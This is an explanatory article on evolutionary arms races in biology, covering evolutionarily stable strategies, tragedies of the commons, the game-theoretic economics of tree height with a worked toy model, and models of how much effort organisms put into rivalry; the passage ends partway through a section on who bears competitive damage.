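# Evolutionary arms races and wasteful escalation in biology

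## What an evolutionary arms race is, and what makes one wasteful

An evolutionary arms race is a process in which each side's adaptations select for counter-adaptations in the other. Faster cheetahs, for example, select for faster gazelles, which in turn select for even faster cheetahs. The two sides may be different species or members of the same species, such as rival stags. Biologists borrowed the phrase from military affairs. Dawkins, in *The Greatest Show on Earth* (2009), traces it to the zoologist Hugh Cott, who wrote in 1940 of a "great evolutionary armament race" between hunters and hunted.

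In many of these races, both sides devote resources to better traits for competing, generation after generation, and neither ends up better off. Natural selection can produce this result because it favors individuals that reproduce more than others in their population, whether or not the population as a whole benefits.

### Selection acts on relative fitness

An individual's fitness is the number of descendants it is expected to leave, compared with others in its population. A variant therefore spreads if its carriers leave more descendants than their rivals, whether the population is growing, stable or shrinking.

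In *The stagnation paradox*, Kokko (2021) considers a million individuals of an ancestral type competing with a million of an evolved type that is 70% fitter, in a place with room for only two million. After one round of competition, the ancestral type has fallen to 740,740 and the evolved type has risen to 1,259,260, a ratio of 1.7 to 1, but the total is still two million. If the competition continues, the ancestral type disappears. Each evolved individual then leaves one descendant on average, just as the ancestors did before the evolved type arrived, because the 70% advantage was only relative to the ancestral type.

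Kokko writes the same point as a sum. Let W be the average number of descendants of the ancestral type and W′ that of the evolved type. Let E be an environment in which nearly all the competitors are ancestral, and E′ one in which nearly all are evolved. Then:

W′(E′) − W(E) = [W′(E) − W(E)] + [W′(E′) − W′(E)]

The first bracket is the advantage a rare newcomer has among ancestors, here 1.7 − 1 = +0.7, and selection responds to this advantage. The second bracket is the newcomers' loss once their competitors are as good as they are, here 1 − 1.7 = −0.7. The geneticist R. A. Fisher called this loss a deterioration of the environment, since an organism's environment includes its neighbours.

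The two brackets need not cancel. A trait that gets more offspring out of the same food may help the whole population, for instance by letting it recover faster after a bad winter, while a trait that works by taking from others can leave the population less productive. Winning a competition therefore doesn't necessarily make a population larger. In a long-running laboratory experiment, evolved strains of *Escherichia coli* generally outnumber their ancestors when the two share a flask, but Kokko points out that they yield fewer cells than the ancestors when each grows alone. The evolved cells are also larger, so this is not a clear case of loss.

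### Frequency dependence, stable strategies and relatedness

The value of large antlers depends on the size of everyone else's, whereas a thick coat keeps an animal warm whatever its neighbours look like. Biologists call selection frequency-dependent when the fitness of a trait depends on how common it and its alternatives are. No trait is then best in every population, so theorists look for one that does at least as well as any alternative once the whole population has it.

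Such a trait is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), which means that once it is common, no rare alternative can beat it. Frozen Evolution's *Evolutionarily stable strategy* credits the definition to John Maynard Smith and George Price, who published it in 1973. The standard illustration is the hawk–dove game, in which two animals meet over a resource worth 4 offspring. A hawk fights until it wins or suffers an injury that leaves it with 8 fewer offspring, and a dove gives way to any hawk. Two doves share the resource and get 2 each. A hawk that meets a dove takes all 4, and the dove gets nothing. Two hawks each have an even chance of winning 4 or losing 8, which averages −2.

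Among doves, a lone hawk earns 4 where the others earn 2, so hawks spread. Among hawks, a lone dove earns 0 where the others earn −2, so doves spread. The London Review of Books' *Evolution and Theory of Games* gives the rule for finding the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), which is that the population settles where the two strategies do equally well. With these numbers, that happens when half of all plays are hawk, and each strategy then earns 1. In a population of only doves, each would earn 2, but hawks would spread once one appeared. Selection stops changing the mix at the ESS, but the definition of an ESS does not require the mix to be good for the population.

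So far the players have been unrelated. Relatedness, written r, measures how much more likely than chance two interacting individuals are to share heritable traits, from 0 for unrelated individuals to 1 for identical copies. Full siblings have an r of 1/2 and first cousins 1/8, which is why the biologist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins.

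The same arithmetic applies to traits that harm others. Suppose a competitive trait gives its bearer 3 extra offspring and leaves a neighbour with 4 fewer. Selection favours the trait if the bearer's gain exceeds the neighbour's loss multiplied by their relatedness, r. The balance is 3 − 0 = 3 between strangers, so the trait spreads. It is 3 − 2 = 1 between full siblings, so the trait still spreads, although each use reduces the total number of offspring by one. It is 3 − 4 = −1 between clones, so selection removes the trait. This calculation assumes that relatives compete with the whole population and not mainly with one another.

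### Dawkins and Krebs's classification

The modern use of the arms-race idea goes back to *Arms races between and within species* (1979), by the Oxford zoologists Dawkins and Krebs. An adaptation in one lineage (a line of descent, such as a species) changes the selection pressure on another, which gives rise to a counter-adaptation. If this happens reciprocally, they wrote, "an unstable runaway escalation" may follow. They discussed what might give one side an advantage, including the life–dinner principle, the idea that prey are under stronger selection than predators because they stand to lose more. They also classified races in two independent ways. A race is symmetric if selection favours the same trait on both sides, and asymmetric if it favours opposed traits, such as attack and escape. Either kind can occur between species or within one.

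Dawkins and Krebs used cuckoos and their hosts as their example of an asymmetric race between species. A cuckoo lays its egg in another bird's nest and leaves the host to raise the chick. Hosts have evolved to reject odd-looking eggs, and cuckoos have evolved eggs that look like the host's own. Yet hosts that are good at spotting a foreign egg are bad at spotting a foreign nestling. Dawkins and Krebs thought that the arms-race view made this less mysterious. According to Wadhawan (2013), in *Evolutionary Arms Races and the Life-Dinner Principle*, they suggested that the chick's gape and begging calls may act on the host's nervous system much as heroin acts on an addict who knows that the drug is deadly and takes it anyway.

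Dawkins and Krebs used ants as their example of an asymmetric race within a species. A queen and her workers both influence how the colony divides its investment between males and new queens. The queen is equally related to her sons and daughters, but her workers share more genes with their sisters than with their brothers. Selection therefore favours workers that shift investment towards sisters, and in some species workers kill males while the queen produces a surplus of them. Dawkins and Krebs warned that cases like this raise special problems because both sides share one gene pool. A gene may be in a worker in one generation and in a queen in another, so the two sides cannot evolve separately as cuckoos and their hosts can.

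Competition between males is the typical symmetric arms race within a species. A stag with larger antlers beats one with smaller antlers, and his sons compete with rivals who are also descended from winners. Dawkins and Krebs suggested that such races might explain Cope's rule, the tendency of many lineages to evolve larger bodies over geological time.

They doubted that symmetric races between species mattered much, because competing species tend to escape competition by diverging, each taking up a different food or habitat. But thirty years later, Dawkins himself called the race between tree species for a place in the canopy symmetrical. Trees have fewer ways to diverge than most competitors, since they all need light and it all comes from above. Even so, many plants do diverge, tolerating shade rather than competing for the canopy.

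One trait can be part of more than one of these races. A gazelle's speed helps it escape cheetahs, and that race is asymmetric. But outrunning the slowest member of its herd may matter more to a gazelle than outrunning the cheetah, and in that race every gazelle is under selection for the same thing.

### Evolutionary change that is not an arms race

Dawkins and Krebs did not hold that most evolution comes from arms races, and several other processes can look like one.

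Other evolving lineages push evolution in a consistent direction, which climate does not. Dawkins and Krebs argued, in a passage that Wadhawan quotes, that if organisms had only the weather to adapt to, evolution would follow the weather's random walk, and any trend would be as likely to reverse as to continue. Queller and Strassmann (2018) similarly write in *Evolutionary Conflict* that physical conditions change slowly, within limits and in no particular direction, while an enemy's evolution usually pulls an organism away from its optimum.

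In one-sided adaptation, a species evolves in response to an opponent that does not evolve in reply. This is hard to rule out because many genetic studies find rapid evolution in one party and never examine the other. Queller and Strassmann concede that these studies leave room for doubt about a two-sided race, since a species might evolve quickly just because the mix of enemies around it keeps changing. They define an arms race as faster reciprocal evolution "specifically due to" the conflict, and the best way to test for that is an experiment that stops one side from evolving. Paterson and colleagues did this in 2010 with a virus that infects bacteria. Virus lines whose hosts could evolve diverged genetically twice as far from their ancestor as lines whose hosts could not, so the hosts' presence accounted for only part of the change and their evolution accounted for the rest.

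Flowers and the bees that pollinate them also shape each other's evolution, but both sides benefit. Dawkins and Krebs listed this case among the ways an arms race can end, with both sides at a "mutual local optimum". Queller and Strassmann offer a sharper test. Two parties are in conflict over an outcome that both can affect, such as the probability that a cheetah catches an impala, if a rise in it raises one party's fitness and lowers the other's. The test applies to outcomes, not to whole relationships. Figs depend on the wasps that pollinate them, yet the two are in conflict over the fig's seeds. Wasps lay eggs in the ovules that would become seeds, and figs evolve ovules that are harder to reach.

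### What "wasteful" means

An arms race is wasteful when everyone in it would have higher fitness if they all put less into it, but no individual gains by doing so alone. Higher fitness here has to mean more descendants, because fitness relative to the population average can't rise for everyone at once.

If two neighbours share a resource that can support 20 offspring and neither competes, each raises 10. A weapon secures enough of the resource for 14 offspring against an unarmed neighbour, but reduces the number its owner can raise by 2. So if one arms, it raises 12 and the other raises 6. If both arm, they split the resource evenly and raise 8 each. Both would do better if neither were armed, but whichever disarms alone drops from 8 to 6.

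The first half of the definition excludes rivalry that only moves resources from losers to winners. Suppose one plant takes all the light from another and then produces as much as the pair would have produced together. The loser is worse off, but Rankin, Bargum and Kokko, in *The tragedy of the commons in evolutionary biology* (2007), do not count this as a tragedy, because total production is unchanged. A loss in the total comes from whatever the winner had to build to win. The second half excludes simple excess. A gazelle with legs so long and thin that they snap also puts too much into speed, but it would do better with shorter legs whatever legs the other gazelles had, so selection corrects the excess.

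An arms race can be wasteful even without weapons or fighting. Migrant birds race to reach the breeding grounds first and claim the best territories. If all of them came later, Kokko notes, the territories would be just as good on average and the birds would presumably arrive in better condition. The definition also fits asymmetric races. If cheetahs and gazelles both slowed down together, the cheetahs could catch as many gazelles as before, and both species could put the resources they saved into offspring. But a species that loses its defences alone becomes vulnerable. Birds on Guam lost theirs during a long period without predators, and the brown tree snake wiped them out when people brought it to the island.

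Biologists usually call such an outcome a tragedy of the commons, meaning competition between individuals that lowers the average fitness of the group. Rankin and colleagues recommend measuring it by comparing the group's actual success with that of a group whose members share the same interests and behave accordingly. *GLUT1 production in cancer cells* (2022) makes that comparison in a model of tumour cells competing for glucose. At the ESS, cells take up more glucose than their metabolism needs, which keeps it from their neighbours, and their fitness is lower than at the "team optimum". Outside models, the best group outcome is hard to observe because selection seldom produces it, but plant breeders have come close. *Kin selection theory and the design of cooperative crops* (2022) attributes some of the great successes of crop breeding to breeders choosing plants that competed less with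 their neighbours, which raised the yield of the whole field.

### Escalation, share and population size

How bad a wasteful arms race gets depends on the answers to three questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

In the simplest mathematical models, a trait in an arms race can escalate without limit, with cheetahs and impalas becoming ever faster, but Queller and Strassmann note that adding the trait's drawbacks to the models can stop the escalation. Trees stop getting taller where another foot of trunk would use more of the individual tree's resources than the extra light would supply. The waste continues even then, because every new generation has to build the trunk again. By contrast, hosts and parasites can keep evolving indefinitely without either side using more resources than before, as rare types gain an advantage, become common and lose it.

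The share of resources devoted to rivalry is the fraction of an organism's disposable resources that goes into outdoing competitors rather than into growth, upkeep or offspring. When an arms race stops escalating, this share may be a twentieth or nearly everything. In the limiting case, total commitment, the organism puts all that remains after bare upkeep into rivalry. A trait's appearance is a poor guide to this share, since a spectacular ornament may take few resources and a plain-looking stem may take many.

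An arms race can be wasteful without shrinking the population. In Kokko's example of the two types, one replaced the other and the total stayed at two million. Where space or food limits numbers, a population can waste much of its potential output and still fill its habitat. Waste among males may be even harder to see, because the number of young depends more on females. A herd of small-antlered elk would father as many calves as a herd of large-antlered ones and put fewer resources into antlers, but the large-antlered herd need not be any smaller. The evidence on real populations is mixed. Large horns appear to raise the risk of extinction in bovids, the family of cattle and antelopes, while studies of sexual selection in general have found effects on populations ranging from harmful to helpful.

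However, nothing in the mechanism protects the population. Dawkins imagines a population of lions that all hunt sparingly. A mutant that hunts without restraint leaves more cubs, so its genes spread, even if the prey are dying out and the lions will die out after them. The 1979 paper had already concluded, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *This Week's Citation Classic* (2008), that an arms race "might eventually hasten extinction of the lineage". It is hard to say how often this happens. Rankin and colleagues distinguish component tragedies, which a group survives, from collapsing tragedies, which continue until the resource or the group is gone. Collapsing tragedies are hard to study because they tend to destroy the population that a biologist would need to observe.

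## Why forest trees build tall trunks

A trunk catches almost no light itself, but it lifts a tree's leaves to where the light is. In a forest, the light is high up largely because other trees have raised their leaves too. This symmetric race ends because canopy trees stop growing taller while they still have resources left for seeds. How much they have left depends on the resources needed to build another metre of trunk and how much more light it would bring.

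### The cost of a metre and the light it brings

Growing tall takes a lot of wood because a tree needs more wood for each leaf the higher its leaves are. Fransson, Brännström and Franklin (2020), in *A tree's quest for light*, modelled a tree growing under its neighbours' canopy. They assumed that each leaf needs its own strip of living wood running down to the roots. With their figures, a kilogram of leaves needs half a kilogram of living trunk wood per metre of height, so a tree with a 30-metre trunk carries 15 kilograms of living trunk wood for every kilogram of leaves.

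The tree uses about 0.45 kilograms of material a year to keep that wood alive. A kilogram of leaves makes at most 4 kilograms a year in full sun, and the tree must also use some of this to maintain its leaves and fine roots. That is enough for the upkeep, but building 15 kilograms of trunk would take nearly four years of the leaves' entire output in full sun, and a young tree under a canopy gets much less light.

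A taller trunk must also be thicker, or it will buckle. In the same model, the smallest safe diameter rises with height to the power 3/2. Doubling a tree's height therefore multiplies that diameter by 2.8 and the volume of wood in the trunk by 16.

Growing another metre may bring a tree little extra light near the forest floor, but it can bring much more just below the top of the canopy. Above the canopy, it adds none because the tree already has full sun. Fransson and colleagues matched the shape of their light curve to measurements from a rainforest. In their simulations, light rose by 7% to 36% of full sunlight per metre where the curve was steepest.

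The best height for a tree depends on how high its neighbours' leaves are. When Fransson and colleagues raised the canopy and kept the light at ground level the same, the best strategy was to put more into the stem before going back to widening the crown. *On strategies of plant behaviour* (Morris, Lundberg and Brown, 2016) reduces this to a simple rule that a tree does best slightly above its neighbours, by just enough to get out of their shade. If every tree followed the rule and height required no resources, the trees would keep getting taller for ever. The race ends at the height where the light gained from another metre would no longer make up for the resources needed to grow it.

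Givnish (1982), in *On the Adaptive Significance of Leaf Height in Forest Herbs*, analysed this game for small plants on the forest floor. A taller herb escapes its neighbours' shade but puts more of its material into stem and less into leaves. Height helps more where the plant cover is denser, so the stable height rises with density. Iwasa, Cohen and Leon (1985), in *Tree height and crown shape, as results of competitive games*, applied similar reasoning to trees. They stressed that higher leaves shade lower ones but not the reverse. In their model, the stable height rises with the number of trees and the amount of leaves on each.

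Falster and Westoby (2003), in *Plant height and evolutionary games*, reviewed 14 of these models and concluded that the vertical structure of the world's vegetation is inefficient for plant growth and is best understood as the outcome of arms races. The models predict that vegetation will be taller where there is more leaf area per square metre of ground, and that plants will grow upwards before they reproduce. In the best strategy that Fransson and colleagues found, the tree also makes seeds last, after widening its crown, growing up to the canopy and widening its crown again.

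### A toy model of the height game

A toy model shows where such a race stops. Its numbers are invented for illustration. Let a tree's fitness be

fitness = (1 − ch) × L(h − H)

where h is the tree's height, H is the height of its neighbours, and c is the fraction of the tree's budget that each metre of trunk takes. L is the light the tree captures, which depends on how far it stands above or below its neighbours. The first factor is the part of the budget left after paying for the trunk, and the second is the light that supplies the budget.

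Suppose each metre of trunk takes one sixtieth of the budget, so a 60-metre trunk would take all of it (1/c = 60 m). A tree level with its neighbours captures one unit of light, so L(0) = 1. Each metre of height above them adds 0.05 units, so L′(0), the slope of the light curve at that point, is 0.05 per metre.

In a stand 10 metres tall, every tree has a fitness of 50/60, or 0.833. A mutant of 11 metres has a fitness of 49/60 × 1.05, or 0.858, so it spreads. Soon the whole stand is 11 metres tall and no tree gets extra light, but the extra metre still lowers every tree's fitness. A 12-metre mutant can then spread in the same way. The process stops at 40 metres, where trees have a fitness of 0.3333 and a mutant one metre taller or shorter has 0.3325.

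The general result comes from asking when a small change in height stops paying for a tree that is level with its neighbours. Setting the derivative of fitness to zero at h = H gives

−c × L(0) + (1 − cH) × L′(0) = 0

and therefore

H = 1/c − L(0)/L′(0)

With a slope of 0.05, the stable height is 60 − 20 = 40 metres. With a slope of 0.2, it is 60 − 5 = 55 metres. At 40 metres, a tree has resources left equivalent to 20 metres of trunk, so growing one more metre would use 5% of them, the same percentage by which it would increase the tree's light. If each metre adds 20% more light, growing taller is worthwhile until another metre would use 20% of the remaining resources, which happens at 55 metres.

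| Extra light per metre, L′(0) | Stable height | Budget spent on trunk | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40 m | 67% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 50 m | 83% | 17% |
| 0.2 | 55 m | 92% | 8% |

In this model, a tree without neighbours would grow no trunk, so all the resources that go into a trunk are used to compete with other trees. Each tree would have a fitness of 1 if they all stayed at ground level, but has a fitness of 0.083 when they all grow to 55 metres, even though it gets the same amount of light.

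Doubling the slope, the extra light gained per metre of height, halves what a tree has left after building its trunk. The remainder would reach zero only if the slope were infinite, so that the slightest advantage in height won all the light. If a metre added less than a sixtieth more light, even the first metre would take more from the tree than it returned, and no trunks would evolve.

Competition for height weakens when each tree has some control over its own light, as a worked example by the forest ecologist Caroline Farrior shows. In *Competitive games among plants*, from the University of Texas at Austin, trees that share all their light with their neighbours evolve to be taller and taller until they have nothing left for reproduction. Farrior then gives each tree partial control of the light above its own patch of ground. A tree now gains only half as much from growing taller, because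 some of the leaves it overtops are its own. The trees stop evolving to be taller while they can still reproduce, although they reproduce much less than a stand of short trees would. In the toy model, halving the gain from 0.2 to 0.1 per metre lowers the stable height by only 5 metres but doubles the resources left over.

The slopes in the table are plausible. The steepest gradients in Fransson and colleagues' simulations, 0.07 and 0.36 per metre, would give stable heights of about 46 and 57 metres in the toy model. But a tree already level with its neighbours would usually gain less from each extra metre than these gradients imply.

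King (1990), in *The Adaptive Significance of Tree Height*, calculated from the resources needed for growth and maintenance that trees in a crowded stand should stop growing taller somewhere below the break-even height, where upkeep would take everything their leaves make. As an illustration, a tree that stopped at 87% of the break-even height would not necessarily use 87% of its output on its trunk. The two percentages match in the toy model only because every metre of height there needs the same upkeep. If upkeep rose with the square of height, the same tree would use 0.87², or 76%, of its output on upkeep. Some of that would go to leaves and roots that it would need even without rivals.

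King tested the model against forest yield tables, which list the expected height and timber volume of a stand at each age. Such tables can show whether height growth slows when a model predicts, but not what share of a tree's sugar goes into wood, because they leave out leaves, fine roots and the sugar the tree burns to stay alive.

### How trees divide their growth

Measuring that share requires data on every part of the tree. Dybzinski, Farrior and colleagues (2011), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategy Carbon Allocation to Foliage, Wood, and Fine Roots*, built a model to predict the share and compared its predictions with 152 real forest stands.

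Trees in the model compete for light and nitrogen. A tree's nitrogen supply depends on how much fine root it has compared with its neighbours. This supply limits how many leaves the tree can build. The leaves make sugar, but the lower ones make less because the upper ones shade them. The tree first uses the sugar for leaves, fine roots and a fixed allocation to seeds, then puts the rest into wood, which makes it taller and its crown wider. Trees that have reached the canopy get full sun and reproduce. Trees below it grow in shade, die at almost three times the rate and leave no seeds.

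To find the ESS for each soil nitrogen level, Dybzinski and colleagues filled a forest with trees that all divided their resources the same way, then introduced a few that divided them differently.

The stable amount of foliage was also the best amount for the whole stand. Trees keep adding leaves until they run out of nitrogen or the lowest leaves would use more energy than they capture. The stable amounts of fine roots and wood, however, differ from what is best for the stand. On poor soil, extra roots take up nitrogen for leaves that will get good light, so competition drives trees to grow many roots. On rich soil, the extra leaves would sit in the tree's own shade and capture little energy, so trees grow fewer roots and have more left for wood.

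Under the published formulas and parameter values, a canopy tree on soil that supports three layers of leaves in the canopy puts about 45% of its new growth into wood, 34% into fine roots and 21% into leaves. With four layers, it puts about 69% into wood, 12% into fine roots and 19% into leaves, so most of the increase in wood comes from the fine roots' share.

The 152 stands show the same pattern. Stands that put a larger share of their growth into wood put a smaller share into fine roots, and the share in leaves is only weakly related to either. This is strong evidence for the model because Dybzinski and colleagues did not use the data to build it or set its parameters.

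The model did worse on absolute amounts. It predicted that fine-root growth would fall as total growth rose, but in the data both rose together. It also predicted no fine roots on the richest soils, which Dybzinski and colleagues call "obviously wrong" and attribute to the model's assumption that water and other nutrients are always plentiful. It could not reproduce the least productive stands, which were all conifers, because the researchers had set its parameters for broadleaved trees.

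Wood can take more than half of a forest's growth. In five especially productive stands reported by Dybzinski and colleagues, total growth ranged from 1,314 to 1,720 grams of carbon per square metre per year, and between 53% and 76% of it went into wood above the ground. These stands were outliers, not typical forests, and the researchers left them off one of their graphs to make the rest readable.

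The share of growth that goes into wood is different from the share that goes into competition. A tree with no neighbours would still need branches to spread its leaves and some stem to carry them. The percentages also cover only growth after the tree has burned sugar for upkeep, so they leave out the sugar used to keep old wood alive. They exclude fine roots too, which are partly a product of competition.

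The model does not show whether the wood is wasted. Dybzinski and colleagues measured a stand's performance by how fast its stems grew, and by that measure the main waste is in the roots, since a stand with fewer fine roots would grow faster. A later version of the model, in Farrior, Dybzinski and colleagues (2013), *Competition for Water and Light in Closed-Canopy Forests*, replaced nitrogen with water as the resource below ground. Farrior (2015) describes its result as a trade-off between two kinds of "competitive overinvestment", in which trees that put less into fine roots put more into wood, and vice versa.

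More resources can also intensify the race. Dybzinski (2014) used the model to study forests in air with more carbon dioxide, which lets leaves make more sugar. The modeled trees competed more for light and put more of their carbon into wood.

### Are tall trunks really wasteful?

Tall trunks are wasteful if the trees in a forest would leave more descendants by all being shorter. No natural forest of cooperating short trees exists for comparison, so the case that trunks are wasteful rests on models and on ruling out other reasons for height. Dwarf wheat, which yields more grain on shorter stems, suggests what trees might gain by staying short.

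One objection is that tall vegetation uses sunlight better. Rainforest reflects about 10% of the sunlight that falls on it and grassland about 25%, because light that bounces off one leaf in a deep canopy is likely to hit another. A forest might therefore be tall even without competition, since a deeper canopy would capture more energy.

Tall trees do absorb more sunlight, but the gain is too small to explain much of a trunk. Going from 75% of sunlight absorbed to 90% is a gain of one fifth. If tall trees in the toy model captured a fifth more light than short ones, fitness at 40 metres would rise from 0.33 to 0.40, still far below the 1 that trees would have on the ground. The real gain is probably smaller, because about half of the energy in sunlight is infrared. Leaves reflect much of the infrared and cannot use the rest for photosynthesis.

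How much useful light a canopy captures depends mostly on how many layers of leaves the light must pass through. In Dybzinski and colleagues' model, five layers let through about 8% of the light whether they are spread over one metre or forty. The typical forest tree also has a long bare stem with its leaves near the top, whereas a deep canopy would have leaves all the way down.

In early theoretical work described in *Latitudinal effects on crown shape evolution* (Lindh, Falster and colleagues, 2018), Iwasa and colleagues found that trees of the same shape should all keep some foliage down to the ground. Satellite data, however, show that most forests consist mainly of top-heavy trees. Vermeulen, in *Crown depth as a result of evolutionary games*, argues that competition explains the difference, because a tree that raises the bottom of its crown is shaded less by its neighbours. On this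 account, the bare trunk results from the arms race rather than serving to deepen the canopy.

A second objection is that height has other uses. The essay *Why Trees Are Tall* considers two: keeping leaves away from animals on the ground and sending seeds farther on the wind. Neither explains the height of the tallest trees. Redwoods can reach 100 metres, while giraffes reach only about 6. The average distance a seed travels increases in proportion to the tree's height, but the extra distance helps less once seeds land clear of their parent's crown and roots.

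These uses mean that the best height for a whole stand is probably well above zero. In the essay's example, every tree in a forest stops at 20 metres, tall enough for both purposes. A mutant that grows to 21 metres would still spread, and then one that grows to 22. So the first part of a trunk may be worth growing even without rivals, and the waste is the extra height that competition adds. No one has measured where useful height ends and waste begins, and that point surely differs between species. Westoby (2002) makes the related point that plant height combines several trade-offs, which researchers should ideally treat separately.

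Wind is a reason for trees to build thick trunks, but not tall ones. In *Wind loads and competition for light sculpt trees into self-similar structures*, Eloy, Fournier and colleagues (2017) simulated the evolution of trees on a virtual island, where they competed for light and gales broke their branches. The simulation began with 32 forests, each of 20,000 trees with random growth strategies. Winners from pairs of forests then competed in a knockout tournament lasting more than 200,000 simulated years.

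The surviving trees had proportions close to those of real trees, even though the model did not include water transport. Competition for light produced their branching pattern, and their response to wind determined the thickness of their trunks and branches. They also had a safety factor of about 3 against breaking.

Much of a tree's wood therefore protects it against storms. But a tall tree needs more of this protection than a short one, since the wind has more leverage on a high crown. Most of this protection is better counted as something the tree needs because it is tall than as a separate benefit.

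Despite these objections, a stand of shorter trees with the same leaves would still capture most of the same light with much less wood, and selection would not keep it short. The objections do show that total wood overstates the waste, because even without competitors, trees would benefit from some height and, at any height, some trunk thickness.

### Does a forest settle on one height?

The toy model predicts that every tree in a stand will be equally tall. Most real vegetation varies in height, but Falster and Westoby found that only one of the 14 models they reviewed could produce a lasting mixture of heights. Lindh and colleagues identify it as Iwasa and colleagues' model, in which trees of several heights can coexist if their crowns are thin enough from top to bottom.

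Trees compete more intensely for height when their crowns are thin, because a tree then needs to be only slightly taller than its neighbour to hold its whole crown above the neighbour's. A small gain in height therefore brings a large gain in light, which pushes the stand towards the height at which growing tall uses up all the trees' resources. The tall trees then have so little left that a plant can do better by not competing.

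The toy model shows how this could happen. A plant with no trunk keeps its entire budget, so it does better than the trees in the 55-metre stand if more than 8% of the light reaches the ground. In the 40-metre stand, it would need more than 33%. The more of their budget the tall trees put into trunks, the easier it is for short plants to live beneath them. A stand at one of the stable heights in the table can resist mutants slightly taller or shorter than the rest, but not necessarily a plant that grows in a completely different way.

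Most height models treat each plant as competing with the average of the whole stand. In *Does the ESS height of plant population still exist*, Xiao, Chen and Wang (2007) modelled each plant as competing with its particular neighbours instead. No stable height existed in their model, because shorter plants could invade a population at the height that had been stable in earlier models. They concluded that theorists should model local interactions directly.

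In another spatial model, from *A signal of competitive dominance in mid-latitude herbaceous plant communities* (2021), short plants can harm their neighbours with chemicals. Taller plants grow faster because they get less shade, but they are more likely to die when they are next to plants of other species. The most common height can be tall, intermediate or short, depending on the strength of these two effects.

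These results weaken the prediction that one height will take over. Competition for light still matters in both models, since a plant's success depends on the height of its neighbors. And the dominant plants in a crowded stand do often end up at similar heights, which raises the question of how this happens.

Nagashima and Hikosaka tested this by changing plants' heights directly, in an experiment described in Botany One's *Height growth regulation in a crowded stand*. They grew *Chenopodium album*, a common weed, in pots packed closely together outdoors, then lifted some pots and lowered others. The lifted plants slowed their upward growth and ended up at about the same height as their neighbours, even though they could have stayed taller and received more light by growing at the same rate. The treatment also changed the thickness of their stems, which suggests a trade-off between growing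 tall and standing firm.

This fits the idea that the best height depends on the neighbours. If a tree in the toy model's 40-metre stand were lifted by 2 metres, its best response would be to grow a trunk 1 metre shorter than its neighbours' and keep the other metre as an advantage. The real plants gave up nearly all of their advantage. One likely reason is that the gain in light levels off quickly once a plant is out of the shade, whereas in the toy model it continues at the same rate. Another is that a plant that stands above the rest is more exposed to wind.

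In a later version of the experiment, the researchers surrounded some plants with artificial neighbours painted black, which block light without changing its colour, and tied others to stakes so that the wind could not bend them. The plants responded to both the colour of the light and mechanical forces, which suggests that light and wind are both involved in how they match heights.

Leaves absorb red light and let through more of the far-red, which is at the edge of what people can see, so light that has passed through leaves is poor in red. *The dynamic relationship between plant architecture and competition* (2014) explains that many plants respond to this by growing their stems faster, and some also produce fewer branches and flowers. A plant can therefore start putting resources into height at the first sign of competition.

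*On the capacity for rapid adaptation and plastic responses to herbivory* (2022) reports an experiment in which the wildflower *Plectritis congesta* grew between 115% and 285% taller as the number of neighbours rose from zero to eight. Plants from populations with a history of grazing were about 25 to 35 centimetres tall with one neighbour and about 75 centimetres with eight. Plants from populations without that history were two to three times as tall as the others when they had few neighbours. Herbivores therefore do not always select for height, and they may select against it in a small herb.

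Plants that can adjust their height need not grow a tall stem where they have no neighbours to overtop. They may also avoid competing for height when they are likely to lose. In *Decision-making in plants under competition* (2017), researchers surrounded *Potentilla reptans*, a creeping plant, with filters that imitated the shade of other vegetation. The plants grew most upright when the simulated neighbours were dense but short enough to overtop, and less upright when the neighbours were tall.

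All of these experiments used small herbs over short periods. A tree is less able to adjust because it cannot take back a trunk it has already built, and a tree that stands alone today may have neighbours within a few years. *Why Trees Are Tall* suggests that this is why trees keep growing even when they have no competition. A tree that waited for rivals before growing would save some wood but lose its head start.

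## How much of its resources an organism is selected to spend on rivalry

Trees in the height game stop growing taller when another metre would reduce their remaining resources by the same percentage as it would increase their light. More general models predict how much of its resources any organism should devote to rivalry, and whether it should ever devote all of them. The simplest predicts that large groups of unrelated individuals will waste nearly everything they have, but this prediction depends heavily on whose resources the competition uses up.

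### A model of competition within a group

Frank (1996), in *Policing and group cohesion when resources vary*, describes a model with two quantities. One individual's competitive effort is z, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average effort in its group is Z. The individual's fitness is

fitness = (z/Z) × (1 − Z)

The first factor is the individual's share of the group's resources. An individual that competes twice as hard as the average gets twice the average share. The second factor is the group's productivity, which falls as members compete harder because, for example, they destroy one another's eggs or overgraze their shared food.

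An individual that competes harder also raises its group's average a little. The size of that increase depends on r, which in this model is the individual's relatedness to its whole group, including itself. In a group of N unrelated individuals, members have a relatedness of 0 to each other, but each makes up 1/N of the group, so r is 1/N, or 0.1 in a group of ten.

To find the stable effort, multiply out the formula, which gives z/Z − z. A small increase in z raises Z by r times as much, so fitness changes at the rate

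1/Z − rz/Z² − 1

At the ESS everyone makes the same effort (z = Z) and a small change brings no gain, so this rate is zero. Therefore (1 − r)/Z = 1, and

stable effort = 1 − r, fitness left over = r

For two strangers, r is 0.5 and the stable effort is 0.5. Each then has a fitness of 0.5, half of what both would have if neither competed. Either one would do worse by changing its effort alone. If it raises its effort to 0.6, the average becomes 0.55 and its fitness falls to (0.6/0.55) × 0.45, or 0.491. If it lowers its effort to 0.4, its fitness falls to 0.489.

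An effort of 0.5 is not stable in a group of ten strangers. A member that raises its effort from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the group's average only to 0.51, and its own fitness rises from 0.5 to 0.576. Harder competitors keep spreading until everyone's effort is 0.9. Each member then has a fitness of 0.1, so competition has destroyed 90% of what the group could have produced. In a group of 100 strangers, it would destroy 99%. The loss approaches but never reaches 100% as groups grow, because every individual bears at least 1/N of the damage it does.

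### Who pays, and who competes with whom

Frank's model measures effort by the damage it does to the group. An effort of 0.9 therefore means that members spend 90% of their resources on rivalry only if all the damage comes from resources diverted to competing. Even then, the model spreads the loss across the group, whereas a stag alone bears the loss of the food it uses to grow antlers.

Dionisio and Gordo (2007), in *Controlling excludability in the evolution of cooperation*, argue that shared damage, and not rivalry itself, is the root of the tragedy. They change Frank's second factor so that a fraction q of the damage falls on the individual that causes it and the group shares the rest. The factor becomes 1 − qz − (1 − q)Z. Solving for the ESS in the same way as before gives a stable effort of

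(1 − r) / [1 + q(1 − r)]

| Who bears the damage | Two strangers | Ten strangers | Very large group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole group (q = 0) | 50% | 90% | nearly 100% |
| Half the competitor, half the group (q = 0.5) | 40% | 62% | 67% |
| The competitor alone (q = 1) | 33% | 47% | 50% |

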